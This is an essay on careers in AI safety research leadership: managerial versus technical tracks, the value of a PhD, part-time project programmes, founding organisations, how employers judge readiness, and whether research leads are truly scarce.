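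Goodall's evidence and the MATS interviews concern different jobs. A university's leader decides which departments should grow and whom to appoint to senior posts. The organisations in the interviews wanted someone to help carry out a direction their leaders had already chosen. On the probe project, a good project manager with little research experience could notice that a contributor had missed two deadlines and find out why. She would be much less likely to suspect that the probe was detecting failed tests instead of false reports. If she also had to decide whether to continue the project, that gap could waste months of several people's time.

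Employers seem to agree, judging by their job requirements. OpenAI wants its technical lead to have four or more years in AI safety. The AI Security Institute looks for a sub-team lead who has done hands-on research on language models and published in leading conferences or journals. These requirements are weaker evidence than a comparison of teams would be, because they show what employers believe will work rather than how their hires performed.

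A people manager in a frontier lab doesn't set the research direction alone, but she decides who has done well. Suppose one contributor publishes a tidy paper on an easy question and another spends six months showing that a promising method doesn't work. A manager who can't judge the research will probably reward the paper, and her team will learn to choose easy questions. She can ask the research lead for an opinion, but then the lead is making the most important part of the decision.

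Anthropic's requirements for this job have become more technical. In 2024 it listed a year of technical experience as something strong candidates might also have. In the later posting, it asks for a background in machine learning or a related field and includes a deep understanding of the team's technical work among the manager's duties. But it doesn't ask for a record of outstanding research in either posting. The claim by 80,000 Hours is convincing for fellowship managers, fairly plausible for lab managers who work closely with a strong research lead, and doubtful for anyone who chooses the research problems.

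### What technical staff want from a ladder

Dual ladders are based on the assumption that technical people want to be promoted. Allen and Katz tested this in *The dual ladder* (1985 working paper, published in *R&D Management* in 1986) by surveying engineers and managers at nine American organisations. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to rise up the technical ladder, rise up the managerial ladder, or work on the projects that interested them most, "irrespective of promotion" (question wording from Delay, *Dual Ladder Delusion*, 2006).

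Interesting projects came first for 45.8%, management for 32.6% and the technical ladder for 21.6%. The preference for projects rose strongly with age. Delay gives the sample as 2,157 people, while Allen and Katz give nearly 1,500 in their abstract. The gap may exist because anyone who gave two options the same top rating had no single preference to count.

The survey may exaggerate how little people care about rank. A commenter on Delay's post pointed out that everybody wants an interesting project, including managers. The project option was also the only one that described the work as challenging and exciting, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing it on a questionnaire. The effect of age is also hard to interpret, because the survey compared people of different ages at one time. Engineers may come to care more about projects as they get older, or those who missed promotion may decide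 they never wanted it much.

Despite those doubts, the result matters for researchers considering the technical track in alignment. A title such as "principal scientist" may be worth less to them than a promise that they can choose their own problems for the next two years. They should ask for both, because rank can help them keep that freedom when priorities change.

Allen and Katz also described how organisations may apply the criteria for a technical ladder strictly for the first few years, but later often promote people for loyalty instead of technical contribution. A researcher can check for this by asking who reached the top technical rank most recently and what they had done. If nobody can name a piece of work, the promotion was probably for something other than technical contribution.

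### What happens when firms promote their best performers

If the technical ladder is weak, management becomes the main reward for good work. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) studies the results of such promotions among sales staff, not researchers, at 131 firms. The Peter principle is the idea that organisations promote people for doing their present job well, until they reach a job they do badly. According to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019), the data included 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 became managers.

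The researchers compared managers' earlier sales with their subordinates' later performance. In a summary published before the study's final version and reposted in Naked Capitalism's *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), they reported that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among workers who became managers, having sold twice as much was associated with a 7.5% smaller improvement in their subordinates' sales.

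Suppose a firm can promote a star who sells 200 units a month or a colleague who sells 100, and either would manage ten people selling 100 each. If it promotes the star, it loses 200 units of personal sales a month instead of 100. The team would also sell roughly 75 fewer units under the star than under the colleague, if the colleague is like the weaker sellers whom firms in the study promoted.

The second loss is hard to interpret because the comparison includes only people whom firms chose to promote. An average seller who wins promotion has usually shown some other strength, such as helping new colleagues, while a star may win it on sales alone. That can make better sellers look like worse managers even if selling and managing are unrelated skills. Promoting an average seller at random might therefore not help the team. The same selection effect may explain the apparent conflict between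 vision and compromise.

Firms may also have a good reason to promote stars, since the hope of promotion makes everyone work harder. But Fin24 notes that a firm can pay people for each sale instead. Alignment organisations can't pay researchers for each discovery, but a technical ladder similarly rewards excellent research without giving the researcher a team to manage.

It's unclear how far the result applies to research. A sales manager doesn't usually decide what the company should sell, whereas a research lead uses her research judgement every day. Good researchers could therefore make better leads on average, even if good sellers make worse managers. The study is a reason to look for evidence that someone can manage before making her a manager, but not a reason to prefer weaker researchers.

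The AI Security Institute's posting for a sub-team lead shows how an employer can understate the importance of management experience. The job includes managing a team, and the description asks for the ability to develop people, but the main selection criteria are research experience, publications, code and working style. The closest thing to management experience is mentoring and feedback, which is listed as an extra. The institute may test for management ability in the behavioural interview, but a strong researcher who has never managed anyone could reasonably conclude from the criteria that it hardly mattered.

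### Trying management before choosing it

A researcher who is unsure which track suits her can learn more from trying the work for a few months than from thinking about it. The trial should match the job she is considering.

| Trial | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise one fellow for 12 weeks | Improving someone else's research | Pay, hiring and poor performance |
| Cover for a manager on leave for two or three months | One-to-ones, conflicts, workload and hiring | Long-term development, and usually pay decisions |
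| Lead a project whose members report to someone else | Setting direction by persuasion | Responsibility for staff |

Supervising a fellow is the easiest trial of management to arrange. Google DeepMind's alignment team encourages members who value outside research to advise external projects, partly because some of its ideas don't need the resources of a frontier lab. At three hours a week, supervising a 12-week fellowship takes 36 hours, or about one working week. Covering for a manager takes far more time, but it lets a researcher do the parts of the job that mentors rarely see, such as telling someone that their work isn't good enough.

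Before starting, she should write down what she expects to enjoy, what she expects to avoid, and how many hours of her own research she hopes to keep. During the trial she can make a short note each Friday. Some useful things to record are:

- whether she cancelled a meeting because her own experiment was going well
- how long she put off an awkward conversation
- which decisions the fellow or team can now make without her
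- how she felt in a week when someone else got a good result and her own work didn't move

The last of these may be the most revealing. If she is pleased with the result and curious what the person will do next, she will probably find management regularly satisfying. If she mostly wishes the result were hers, she may be happier as a technical lead or senior contributor. One bad week is weak evidence, and almost everyone finds the first month tiring, so she should give more weight to the notes from the final month.

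She also needs to hear from the people she supervised. A fellow who may want a reference from her is unlikely to criticise her directly, so a research manager or the returning manager should ask on her behalf. The fellows' answers can reveal serious problems, such as a fellow who was afraid to bring her bad results. But they can't reliably show how good a manager she would become, because the outcome with one fellow depends heavily on the fellow. The trial is better evidence of whether she wants the job.

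A researcher's trial period as a manager is reversible only if she and her employer agree beforehand on how she will return to research. They should put the end date in writing, say who will take over the people she supervises, and confirm that her rank and pay won't fall if she goes back. Telling the team at the start that the arrangement is temporary makes her return look planned rather than like a failure. She should also keep one small research project going so that the code and methods are still familiar when she returns.

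If she decides against management halfway through, she should normally finish the fellowship or stay until the manager returns, because the people she supervises didn't choose to be part of her trial of management. When she leaves, she can write a page on each person, covering their current project, the decisions they already make alone and anything she has promised them. If she accepts the permanent job instead, she can ask for a review after six months with the same right to return. Some employers will refuse or offer a return only at a lower rank, so she should find out before she gives up her research.

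## Getting a first lead role and judging who is ready

A researcher who wants to lead still needs somebody to let her do it. She can do a PhD and leave with her own research direction, take on more decisions within a team until she runs part of it, lead a project in a part-time programme, or found an organisation. Some leads combine two of these.

| Route | What it teaches best | What it costs | Whom it suits |
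|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Coming up with ideas, testing them and defending them | Up to five years on low pay, often with little support | Someone who wants her own agenda and has found a good supervisor |
| Growing into the role | Execution, engineering and how an organisation makes decisions | Less freedom, and a wait for an opening that may never come | A strong contributor whose manager likes to delegate |
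| Part-time programme | Scoping a small project, picking a team and supervising it | Roughly 25 to 140 hours over three months | Someone with research experience who has never led |
| Founding an organisation | Setting direction, hiring and fundraising, all at once | A year or more, and much of her research time | An experienced researcher with a problem nobody else will take on |

### The case for a PhD

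*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the fullest argument for a PhD. It mainly presents the opinions of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI. He thinks the ability to generate new research ideas and pick out the best ones sets leads apart, and that it typically takes about five years to learn. He doubts that anyone can aim at it directly, because people who set out to be "ideas people" in a technical field rarely succeed. They have to try many ideas and see what happens.

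A good supervisor speeds this up by quickly judging ideas that could take six months to test, as in Nanda's training methods. A PhD student can also compare her supervisor's reasoning with that of other professors, postdocs and senior students. Gleave thinks a student is on her way to becoming a lead when her judgement starts to differ from her supervisor's.

She also gets unusual freedom, with three to five years of funding, which is long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas if her supervisor is hands-off. Labs often set agendas from the top, so a contributor there mostly practises carrying out other people's ideas. An independent researcher can work on anything but usually has no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every two weeks.

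His claim is narrower than the title suggests. He says a PhD is not the best preparation for most jobs in AI safety, and that someone who wants to be an excellent engineer will learn faster on a great team. He also admits that PhD students learn to predict whether a project will work, but learn very little about judging whether the result would matter for safety. They have to learn that elsewhere, such as in internships or a reading group that argues about other people's agendas.

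The evidence that a PhD prepares people to lead research is weak. Gleave observes that most research leads in industry labs seem to have a PhD. But Rogers-Smith noted in 2022 that lead roles tended to go to people with PhDs, so the degree may have helped them get the role without teaching them how to lead.

### Misery, time and short timelines

Many people avoid PhDs because they expect to be miserable. Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but he suspects it may be just as bad among independent researchers and at some alignment non-profits. He attributes many of the complaints to open-ended research itself. If he is right, a researcher who skips the PhD for this reason may face the same problem when she becomes a lead. If the cause is isolation or a neglectful supervisor, working somewhere else would help. She can find out which applies to her by spending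 a few months on an open-ended project with good support.

Nanda objects more to the time a PhD takes. He told 80,000 Hours, half joking, that the most important reason for his early success was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". But his full answer was that students should treat a PhD as a place to learn, and leave when a serious organisation offers them a better research job. He persuaded Josh Engels, who was doing a PhD in interpretability, to leave a few years early and join his team, though he admits to being biased. But he thinks the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place than industry to learn how. His view is fairly close to Gleave's, especially as both think the choice of supervisor or team matters more than the choice between academia and industry.

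One objection to a PhD is that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, might arrive before the student graduates. Gleave accepts that a PhD looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. If it takes ten, he says, she would still have about five years to work as a lead. But a researcher who thinks it will probably arrive within ten years also has to allow for it arriving in three.

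A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose she gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within *h* years, and the yearly risk stays constant. The chance that it hasn't arrived by year *t* is 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>. Adding up these chances over all future years gives the working time she can expect, and the share that falls after a five-year PhD is 2<sup>−5/*h*</sup>. If her PhD work does nothing for safety, her later work has to be better by a factor of

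2<sup>5/*h*</sup>

to make up for the delay. That comes to 1.4 when *h* is ten years, 2 when it is five and 5.7 when it is two. If she writes her thesis on alignment and it is worth half as much as the work she would have done in a job, the factors fall to 1.2, 1.5 and 3.3. So with a median of ten years, the PhD only has to make her somewhat better. With a median of two, it would have to transform her. The model treats all years before arrival as equally important, and it ignores her option to leave early, which makes starting a PhD less of a gamble.

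### Growing into the role

Nanda has only an undergraduate degree. He did internships in quantitative finance, planned a master's, and changed his mind when the pandemic began. He then spent a year doing three AI safety internships, each at a different lab, and didn't much enjoy any of them. Chris Olah hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team, where he came to love the subject. He later joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. A few months after he arrived, the team's lead decided to step down, and Nanda took over during the following months without knowing whether he would be good at it.

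He says this was mostly luck. He had entered interpretability when it was tiny, and people in a fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. He advises being in places where such openings occur and accepting them if failure wouldn't do much harm. Besides luck, it helped that he enjoys supervising people, which he thinks many researchers do only grudgingly.

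Someone who copied his path today would find a more crowded field. 80,000 Hours estimated that hundreds of people were contributing to interpretability by 2025. They would have a better chance of becoming senior quickly in a newer subfield. Nanda also gives the example of Arthur Conmy, whose rise depended less on a sudden vacancy. Conmy was a fellow under Nanda at MATS and now runs a DeepMind team that tries to get interpretability methods into the company's products.

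Gleave objects that contributors on this route don't practise choosing ideas. Nanda agrees that some teams want people only as engineers, or let them do research only on a specific agenda. A contributor can test her own team by asking to make one small decision that is normally her manager's, such as what the group should try next. If she still hasn't chosen a project after a year, she is probably improving as a contributor without becoming a lead.

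### Leading a part-time project

A researcher whose employer won't give her a project to lead can propose one to AI Safety Camp or SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. Both are remote programmes of about three months in which she recruits a team and leads it alongside her other work.

For its January to April 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp accepted research leads who were at least a year into a PhD or had completed a safety research programme or internship, though other research experience could count. Leads had to work at least 10 hours a week, or about 140 hours in all, and the programme had no money for stipends. For its spring 2026 round, SPAR asked for more research experience, similar to that of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. It required only 2 to 10 hours a week and offered grants of up to $30,000 for expenses such as compute. AI Safety Camp expects to provide up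 to $1,000 per project in its 12th edition if it raises enough money.

AI Safety Camp gives new leads more help with the proposal. An organiser discusses it with each applicant, who revises it before the organisers judge it. They ask how success would make the world safer, whether a remote team could do the work in three months, what harm the project might cause, and whether the lead will let her team down. The idea doesn't have to be original, but she has to understand why it is worth pursuing.

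Both programmes let the lead choose her team, which gives her practice at hiring that contributors rarely get. But she may have few applicants to choose from. In SPAR's autumn 2025 round, one project drew 249 applications and another drew five. An unknown lead should expect a number closer to five, and should describe the project clearly enough that five good people would want to join.

The project also has to be small. According to Kairos, which runs SPAR, that round had 309 mentees on 80 projects, or just under four per project. Four people working 10 hours a week for 13 weeks put in 520 hours, while the three full-time contributors on the probe project would put in 1,440 over 12 weeks. Part-time contributors also lose hours to catching up. A lead who plans a project sized for a full-time team will learn about overruns but little about how to finish a project.

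SPAR tells prospective mentors that they will develop research management skills. That seems reasonable, since mentors select people, supervise them and depend on their results. AI Safety Camp reports that projects from its 2025 edition led to papers, grants and full-time jobs, but a list of successes doesn't show how common those outcomes are.

### Founding an organisation

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and prolific writers and too little to people who start organisations, which slows its growth. He discloses that he is a founder and calls many of his claims hot takes. A commenter gave a clearer reason to agree with him, arguing that an ordinary hire adds only the difference between her and the next-best candidate, while an organisation and all its jobs might not exist without its founder.

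Other commenters thought founding an organisation was a poor first job. A founder constantly has to judge what is best, without a mentor and often without a clear sign when she is wrong. One commenter recommended getting some experience in the field first, and struggled to name a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another pointed out that a normal start-up gets feedback from its customers, while an AI safety non-profit gets it mostly from funders, AI companies and what is prestigious in the Bay Area. That is a bad way to develop research taste, because a funder can like a proposal that produces no useful research.

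The founder of Formation Research started with an MSc and a small grant. *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things* describes eight weeks of planning with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and then about nine months of full-time work before the organisation made solid progress. Outside help kept the legal work to about 5% of the founder's time. About a year and a half after an early funding application, the organisation was still recruiting its founding team.

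Marius Hobbhahn had more research training when he started. His CV lists a PhD in Bayesian machine learning at Tübingen from 2020 to 2023, with a part-time research fellowship during the final year at Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. In Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he says his time in Tübingen gave him many of the foundations for his current work. His path supports Gleave's case, although his thesis wasn't about safety.

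Founding an organisation can also take a researcher away from research. Apollo Research now lists Hobbhahn as chief executive and Alexander Meinke as head of research. By January 2026 it was building a separate product arm while continuing its research (Apollo Research, 2026). Someone who mainly wants to set a scientific direction could start a team inside an existing organisation instead. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, by draganover and Robertson, describes building a team over four months within Arcadia Impact in London. The team has eight people and works closely with the AI Security Institute's alignment team.

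People hear about Nanda, Hobbhahn and Gleave because their paths worked, and rarely hear about contributors who waited five years for a vacancy. Suppose 1,000 people do a PhD and 20 become leads, while 100 try to rise within a team and 5 become leads. The PhD would account for four times as many leads, even though each person who chose it had a 2% chance instead of 5%. A fair comparison would follow everyone who started each route, so the success stories are more useful for learning what a route involves than for choosing a route.

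### What employers trust

Hiring managers have to judge people whose best work was usually a group effort. In late 2025, hiring managers and others told MATS Research that the best evidence is having worked with the candidate directly, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Either counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Hiring managers have few senior people to supervise new staff, so they need hires who can work without much help.

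Ordinary academic references are weak evidence that someone is ready to lead because, as one person put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are ready. A careful referee who recommends 80% of those who are ready and 20% of those who aren't would recommend 16 of each, so her recommendation raises an applicant's chance of being ready from 20% to 50%. A generous professor who recommends 95% of those who are ready and 90% of those who aren't would recommend 19 who are ready and 72 who aren't, so his recommendation raises the chance to only 21%. Even the careful referee's recommendations are wrong half the time in this example, so an employer should want a second source of evidence.

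MATS has a stake in this finding, since its mentors write the kind of reference employers say they want. BlueDot Impact also spoke to more than ten hiring managers, but it described a typical research lead differently, as a recognised expert who has taken research from the first question to publication, asks questions that open up new directions, and has a strong professional network. It found that employers would accept a strong record from outside AI safety if the candidate cared about the risks. The two accounts probably describe different stages of hiring. A good paper gets an unknown candidate noticed, and Nanda calls it a portable credential because it counts wherever the candidate wrote it. But it doesn't show which decisions the candidate made. A reference can show that, though employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to judge someone's independence.

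### Evidence that someone is ready

The results of two or three projects depend too much on luck to show whether a candidate is ready to lead, so an employer should look for decisions she made and people who saw her make them.

| Evidence | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| A project she chose and defended | She is first author of a paper, but her mentor supplied the question | She has a dated proposal with the alternatives she rejected, and can say which criticism made her change it |
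| A project she stopped | It faded out when people lost interest | She set a condition for stopping, applied it, and moved the team to something better |
| A junior researcher who improved | She supervised three fellows who all published | One of them can name decisions that he used to bring to her and now makes well alone |
| An idea that others took up | People cited the paper or liked the talk | Another team spent weeks of its own time on the idea and changed its plans as a result |

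Each weak form of evidence could also fit someone who has never led. A candidate's three strong fellows might have published under any supervisor. The employer learns something about her mentoring if one of them says he used to run every experiment he could think of, and she taught him to start with the one most likely to prove him wrong.

Candidates tend to hide projects they stopped, though their reasons for stopping are very informative. For example, Apollo Research reported after its first year that LIB, one of its interpretability projects, had produced mainly negative results, and that the organisation had moved to large models before it was sure enough about the small ones. An interviewer given a similar explanation can ask what result on the small models would have been enough. A good answer is specific, and a former colleague can confirm whether the candidate thought so at the time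 or worked it out later.

An employer who insists on all four in their strong form will mostly find people who already lead. For a first role, it seems more reasonable to require only the first and one of the others. The first is needed because choosing problems is the part of the job that nobody else will do for a new lead.

Employers also risk selecting for whatever is easiest to score. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved as MATS grew. A critic replied that by the end of a recent programme half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone who had attended two cohorts found this partly true, but thought most participants were very concerned about the risk. Both sides could be right, because a coding test doesn't measure whether someone understands why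 a problem matters. A lead needs that understanding to choose the next project, though a contributor may manage without it.

### Candidates without the right references

Relying on references from trusted colleagues works badly for people who don't know any. Suppose two researchers have done equally good work, one in London with a mentor every lab knows and the other in Nairobi with a professor no lab knows. Employers will discount the professor's letter, while the mentor's reference is the kind of evidence they value most. Employers lose too, because referees may favour people who think as they do.

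Fellowships are meant to open the network to newcomers, but they have become hard to get into. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). SPAR reaches further, with mentees in 55 countries in autumn 2025 and past mentors from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. But a mentor who spends two hours a week on a project can say less about a candidate than one who worked with them every day.

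An outsider can still get her work in front of someone whose opinion counts. Nanda advises writing to a paper's first author, or to someone who joined a team in the last six months, instead of the team's famous lead. These people have more time and can pass good work on. A short message with one specific question about their research is more likely to get an answer than a request for mentoring.

Some organisations suggested four-week work trials to MATS. They thought trials could screen four to five times as many candidates, though with less research output, and the candidate would need no reference because the employer would see her work directly. Even three months is too short to judge independence, but a trial can leave the important decisions to the candidate, whereas in a fellowship the mentor often makes them. She could spend the first week choosing between three problems and writing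 a one-page scope, then direct a staff member for a few hours a week, and finally recommend whether to continue. This would show what she does without instructions, though it wouldn't test her long-term judgement. The employer should pay her and allow part-time or remote trials, or it will exclude anyone who can't leave a job for a month.

The other proposal is for every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. The evaluations would be most useful if mentors compared each fellow with others they had supervised and listed the decisions the fellow had made alone. Once jobs depend on the scores, mentors who like their fellows will be tempted to inflate them, which would make the evaluations as useless as professors' recommendation letters. A programme could discourage this by showing employers each mentor's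 average score, and by checking a year later whether the fellows rated as independent really were. Evaluations would not help a researcher who never got into a programme, so a paid trial is the better remedy for her.

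## Why organisations say research leads are scarce

Employers rely on trusted references partly because they have too few experienced researchers to supervise new staff. They often call this a shortage of research leads. Interviews provide fairly good evidence that people who can supervise others are hard to find. There is much weaker evidence that organisations lack people with ideas for new agendas, and some evidence suggests they don't.

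### What the interviews found

MATS began its 2024 study to check the often-repeated claim that AI safety is mainly short of research leadership. Its staff held 31 anonymous interviews, each 30 minutes to two hours long, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. Early in the study, yams and colleagues found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership capacity, and even there skill with people often mattered more than insight into research.

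At the end of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. He concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people who can supervise and mentor others, and that this is a major limit on their growth. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many interviewees described the shortage. When a reader asked whether the 2024 findings had held up, he replied that MATS hadn't formally checked.

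In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications reported trouble finding people who can own and lead work independently and who care about the risks from AI. That description fits a good engineer or communications lead as well as a research lead. BlueDot also has a stake in this finding, because it recommends its own course to people who lack background in AI safety.

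In a January 2026 article based on its conversation with Ryan Kidd, 80,000 Hours also called research management a substantial bottleneck and said the field lacks executives, founders and mid-career professionals. It added that other leaders were telling it similar things. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said hiring managers tell him that they have the money and a clear need, but that applicants don't meet their standard.

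The broadest source is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a forum review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Its author had been in the field for only four months but asked more experienced people for comments. The review concludes that training programmes supply plenty of young technical researchers, but that the field is short of senior people to mentor them. The author found only anecdotes on whether AI safety has too few leaders of organisations.

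These sources are less independent than their agreement suggests. Kidd co-wrote the 2024 study, guided and edited Teichman's, supplied the 80,000 Hours article and commented on the forum review, whose author says that most of it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. Kidd probably sees more hiring in AI safety than almost anyone, so his view deserves weight, but its five appearances shouldn't count as independent evidence. BlueDot's interviews are the most independent source, but also the vaguest about research leads.

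### Four different shortages

"Scarce" refers to at least four kinds of people in these accounts.

| Who is scarce | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors for junior researchers | MATS Research heard about this shortage across technical organisations in late 2025 | It gives no count of mentors or of unmet demand |
| Research managers | Organisations with 10–30 staff ranked Amplifiers above Iterators in 2024 | Capable people may exist but not want the job |
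| People who set new agendas | Most technical organisations interviewed in 2025 expected to value them more within two years | Few organisations wanted to hire one in 2024 |
| Staff who need little supervision | Both BlueDot and MATS Research heard that employers want them | Almost any employer would prefer such people |

In the comments on the 2024 study, one of the MATS interviewers said that a common request was for about 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. Connectors, the people who set a new direction, would make up only 2–3% of those hires. The same interviewer estimated that one manager lets an organisation take on another five to ten Iterators, so a shortage of managers can hold back the whole organisation.

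Anthropic's interpretability team was short of managers in 2024. One of its members commented that the team considered managers its most important hire. It needed someone with research or engineering experience who enjoyed managing people and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. The interviewer predicted that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would relax its requirements, much as Google DeepMind had by separating people managers from research leads. But Anthropic's later posting for the job asked for more technical background. Perhaps the shortage had eased, or perhaps the team thought a manager who couldn't follow the research would be worse than a vacancy.

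Research managers may be scarce because few people want to do the work. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who want to reduce risks from AI usually hope to do research themselves. The forum review adds that in most fields leaders gain status and pay, while people who run AI safety organisations often get no more of either than technical researchers. If that is the cause, organisations could get more managers from their existing staff by giving managers better pay and more credit.

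### How the supervision bottleneck works

MATS Research describes a self-perpetuating shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little help. Juniors who could have learned to work independently don't get the chance, and a few years later there are still too few people who can supervise.

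Suppose a lead can spare six hours a week for supervision. An independent researcher needs half an hour a week and a junior needs two hours, so she can supervise twelve independent researchers or three juniors. If her time is the limit, the organisation should compare candidates by how much they produce per hour of supervision. By that measure, a junior would have to produce more than four times as much as an independent researcher to be the better hire. An organisation may therefore reject a promising junior even though it could afford the salary.

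Some managers already have far more people than this lead could handle well. Kidd says some at OpenAI have 10 to 20 reports, and he believes one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. He thinks this is why teams look for people who can soon become leads or managers.

Fast growth would produce a shortage of leads even in an organisation that trained people well. Kidd says that FAR.AI doubles in size each year and that Anthropic's alignment science team triples. An organisation that doubles each year might start with 10 leads and 40 contributors. If contributors need three years to become ready, and their start dates are evenly spread, about 27 of them will be ready within two years. If one in four of those becomes a lead, the organisation will then have about 17 leads among 200 staff, or almost 11 contributors per lead instead of 4. It can recruit leads from elsewhere, but that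 leaves other teams with fewer.

The numbers entering the field are large. The forum review estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. The mentors they need depend on how many each mentor takes in a year:

| Fellows per mentor per year | Mentors for 2,000 fellows | Mentors for 2,500 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 125 | about 156 |
| 4 | 500 | 625 |

The load of sixteen fellows a year is based on Nanda's intake of eight every six months. The load of four is based on a mentor who takes two fellows in each of two cohorts, which is close to the average at MATS. The table is only arithmetic on these assumed loads. The review doesn't explain the source of its figure for fellows, which may count some people twice because, according to *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, some people move from one fellowship to another instead of taking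 a job.

The table also doesn't show a shortage of mentors, because programmes normally find a mentor for each fellow before admitting them. Finding supervisors is harder once the fellows finish. If half of them found research jobs and each needed two hours of supervision a week, they would need 2,000 to 2,500 hours a week in total. At six hours per lead, that would require roughly 330 to 420 leads, in addition to those already supervising other staff. Another group of fellows would finish the following year.

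More money for training could ease or worsen the shortage of research leads. In September 2026 Kairos, which runs SPAR, announced it had raised $50 million for "talent infrastructure", according to the forum's topic page *Building the field of AI safety*. If it spends most of that on attracting newcomers, more people will compete for the same supervisors. Paying experienced researchers to mentor, or training contributors to supervise, would address the shortage more directly.

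The cycle doesn't fully explain why an organisation would leave a post empty. If our lead can find only four independent researchers, they take up two of her six hours, and she could use the other four hours to supervise two juniors. An organisation that still hires nobody must see some further drawback to hiring a junior. MATS Research heard that organisations can't risk hiring mistakes when supervision is so scarce, and a weak hire can take up much more than two hours a week. The lead may also think she would get more done by spending those hours on her own research. Both concerns are reasonable, but acting on them is partly a choice about risk, so the number of available supervisors is not the only limit.

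### Signs that the shortage is narrower

In 2024, few organisations showed much interest in hiring Connectors, although most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. One interviewee complained that many people who claim to have big ideas don't have very good ones. MATS was also receiving many applications from aspiring Connectors. Funders of independent researchers thought they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

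In the late 2025 interviews, current demand was again strongest for Iterators. Interviewees expected demand to shift towards Connectors, mainly because they thought AI would take over more of the experimental work.

Low demand from employers is weak evidence about how many new agendas the field needs. A commenter on the 2024 study said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Kidd says people who are good at starting new lines of research are usually already running an organisation. Teichman thinks training more people to set agendas might help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones, even though employers mostly ask for the second group.

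A would-be lead still has to find someone to pay her. One research lead, replying to Gleave's case for doing a PhD, argued that the options were poor. Large funders mostly wanted work in narrow areas, and a suitable organisation might not exist. An academic would have to teach a lot for less pay, and smaller grants could take more than three months to arrive and last only a year. This lead was considering leaving the field for a while. Gleave agreed that the lack of good options was an important problem. He said there was huge demand for research leads in general, but the people hiring and funding them often had narrow interests and little time to understand an unfamiliar agenda.

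A lab can report a shortage of research leads while an experienced researcher reports a shortage of jobs, and both can be right. For example, the lab may urgently need someone to run its work on monitors, but the researcher wants to lead a theoretical project that no lab has chosen.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), the largest survey among these sources, reports what Barnes and Benjamin Todd heard from 38 people running leading organisations. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Research leads were not singled out. The survey covered much more than technical research, and Barnes gives no figures for how often each answer came up. It is some evidence that other shortages are at least as pressing across the field, but weak evidence about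 any one research team.

Experienced professionals from other fields also report great difficulty entering AI safety. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government, described it as the most complicated career change they had made. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the thirteen came forward after reading about the problem, so the sample probably leaves out people who found the change easy. Many of the thirteen also wanted work outside research, but some of their experience is in managing people and projects, which growing research organisations say they need.

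*AI safety is maturing* reports employers' views, based on eight responses, mostly from organisations in governance and field-building. It groups research management with operations and other jobs that call for broad skills. Most respondents filled such jobs mainly through personal connections. Several thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to develop. One commenter who had run an AI safety group doubted that anyone could learn enough about the field that fast without a lot of individual mentoring. If these respondents are right, some organisations are turning people away for lacking knowledge they could gain in weeks. Not every organisation struggles to fill these jobs, however. The head of one small research organisation said it had recently filled its hardest operations post through a referral.

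MATS Research found that some larger, established organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them. Training more leads to supervise new staff wouldn't help those organisations grow until the limits changed.

### Too few people, too few posts or poor selection

Organisations might find leads scarce because too few people can do the job. The strongest evidence is that teams with money say they can't find people who meet their standard. Rapid growth also makes a shortage plausible, since leads take years to develop. But these reports rest on employers' own judgement of applicants, and employers rarely find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

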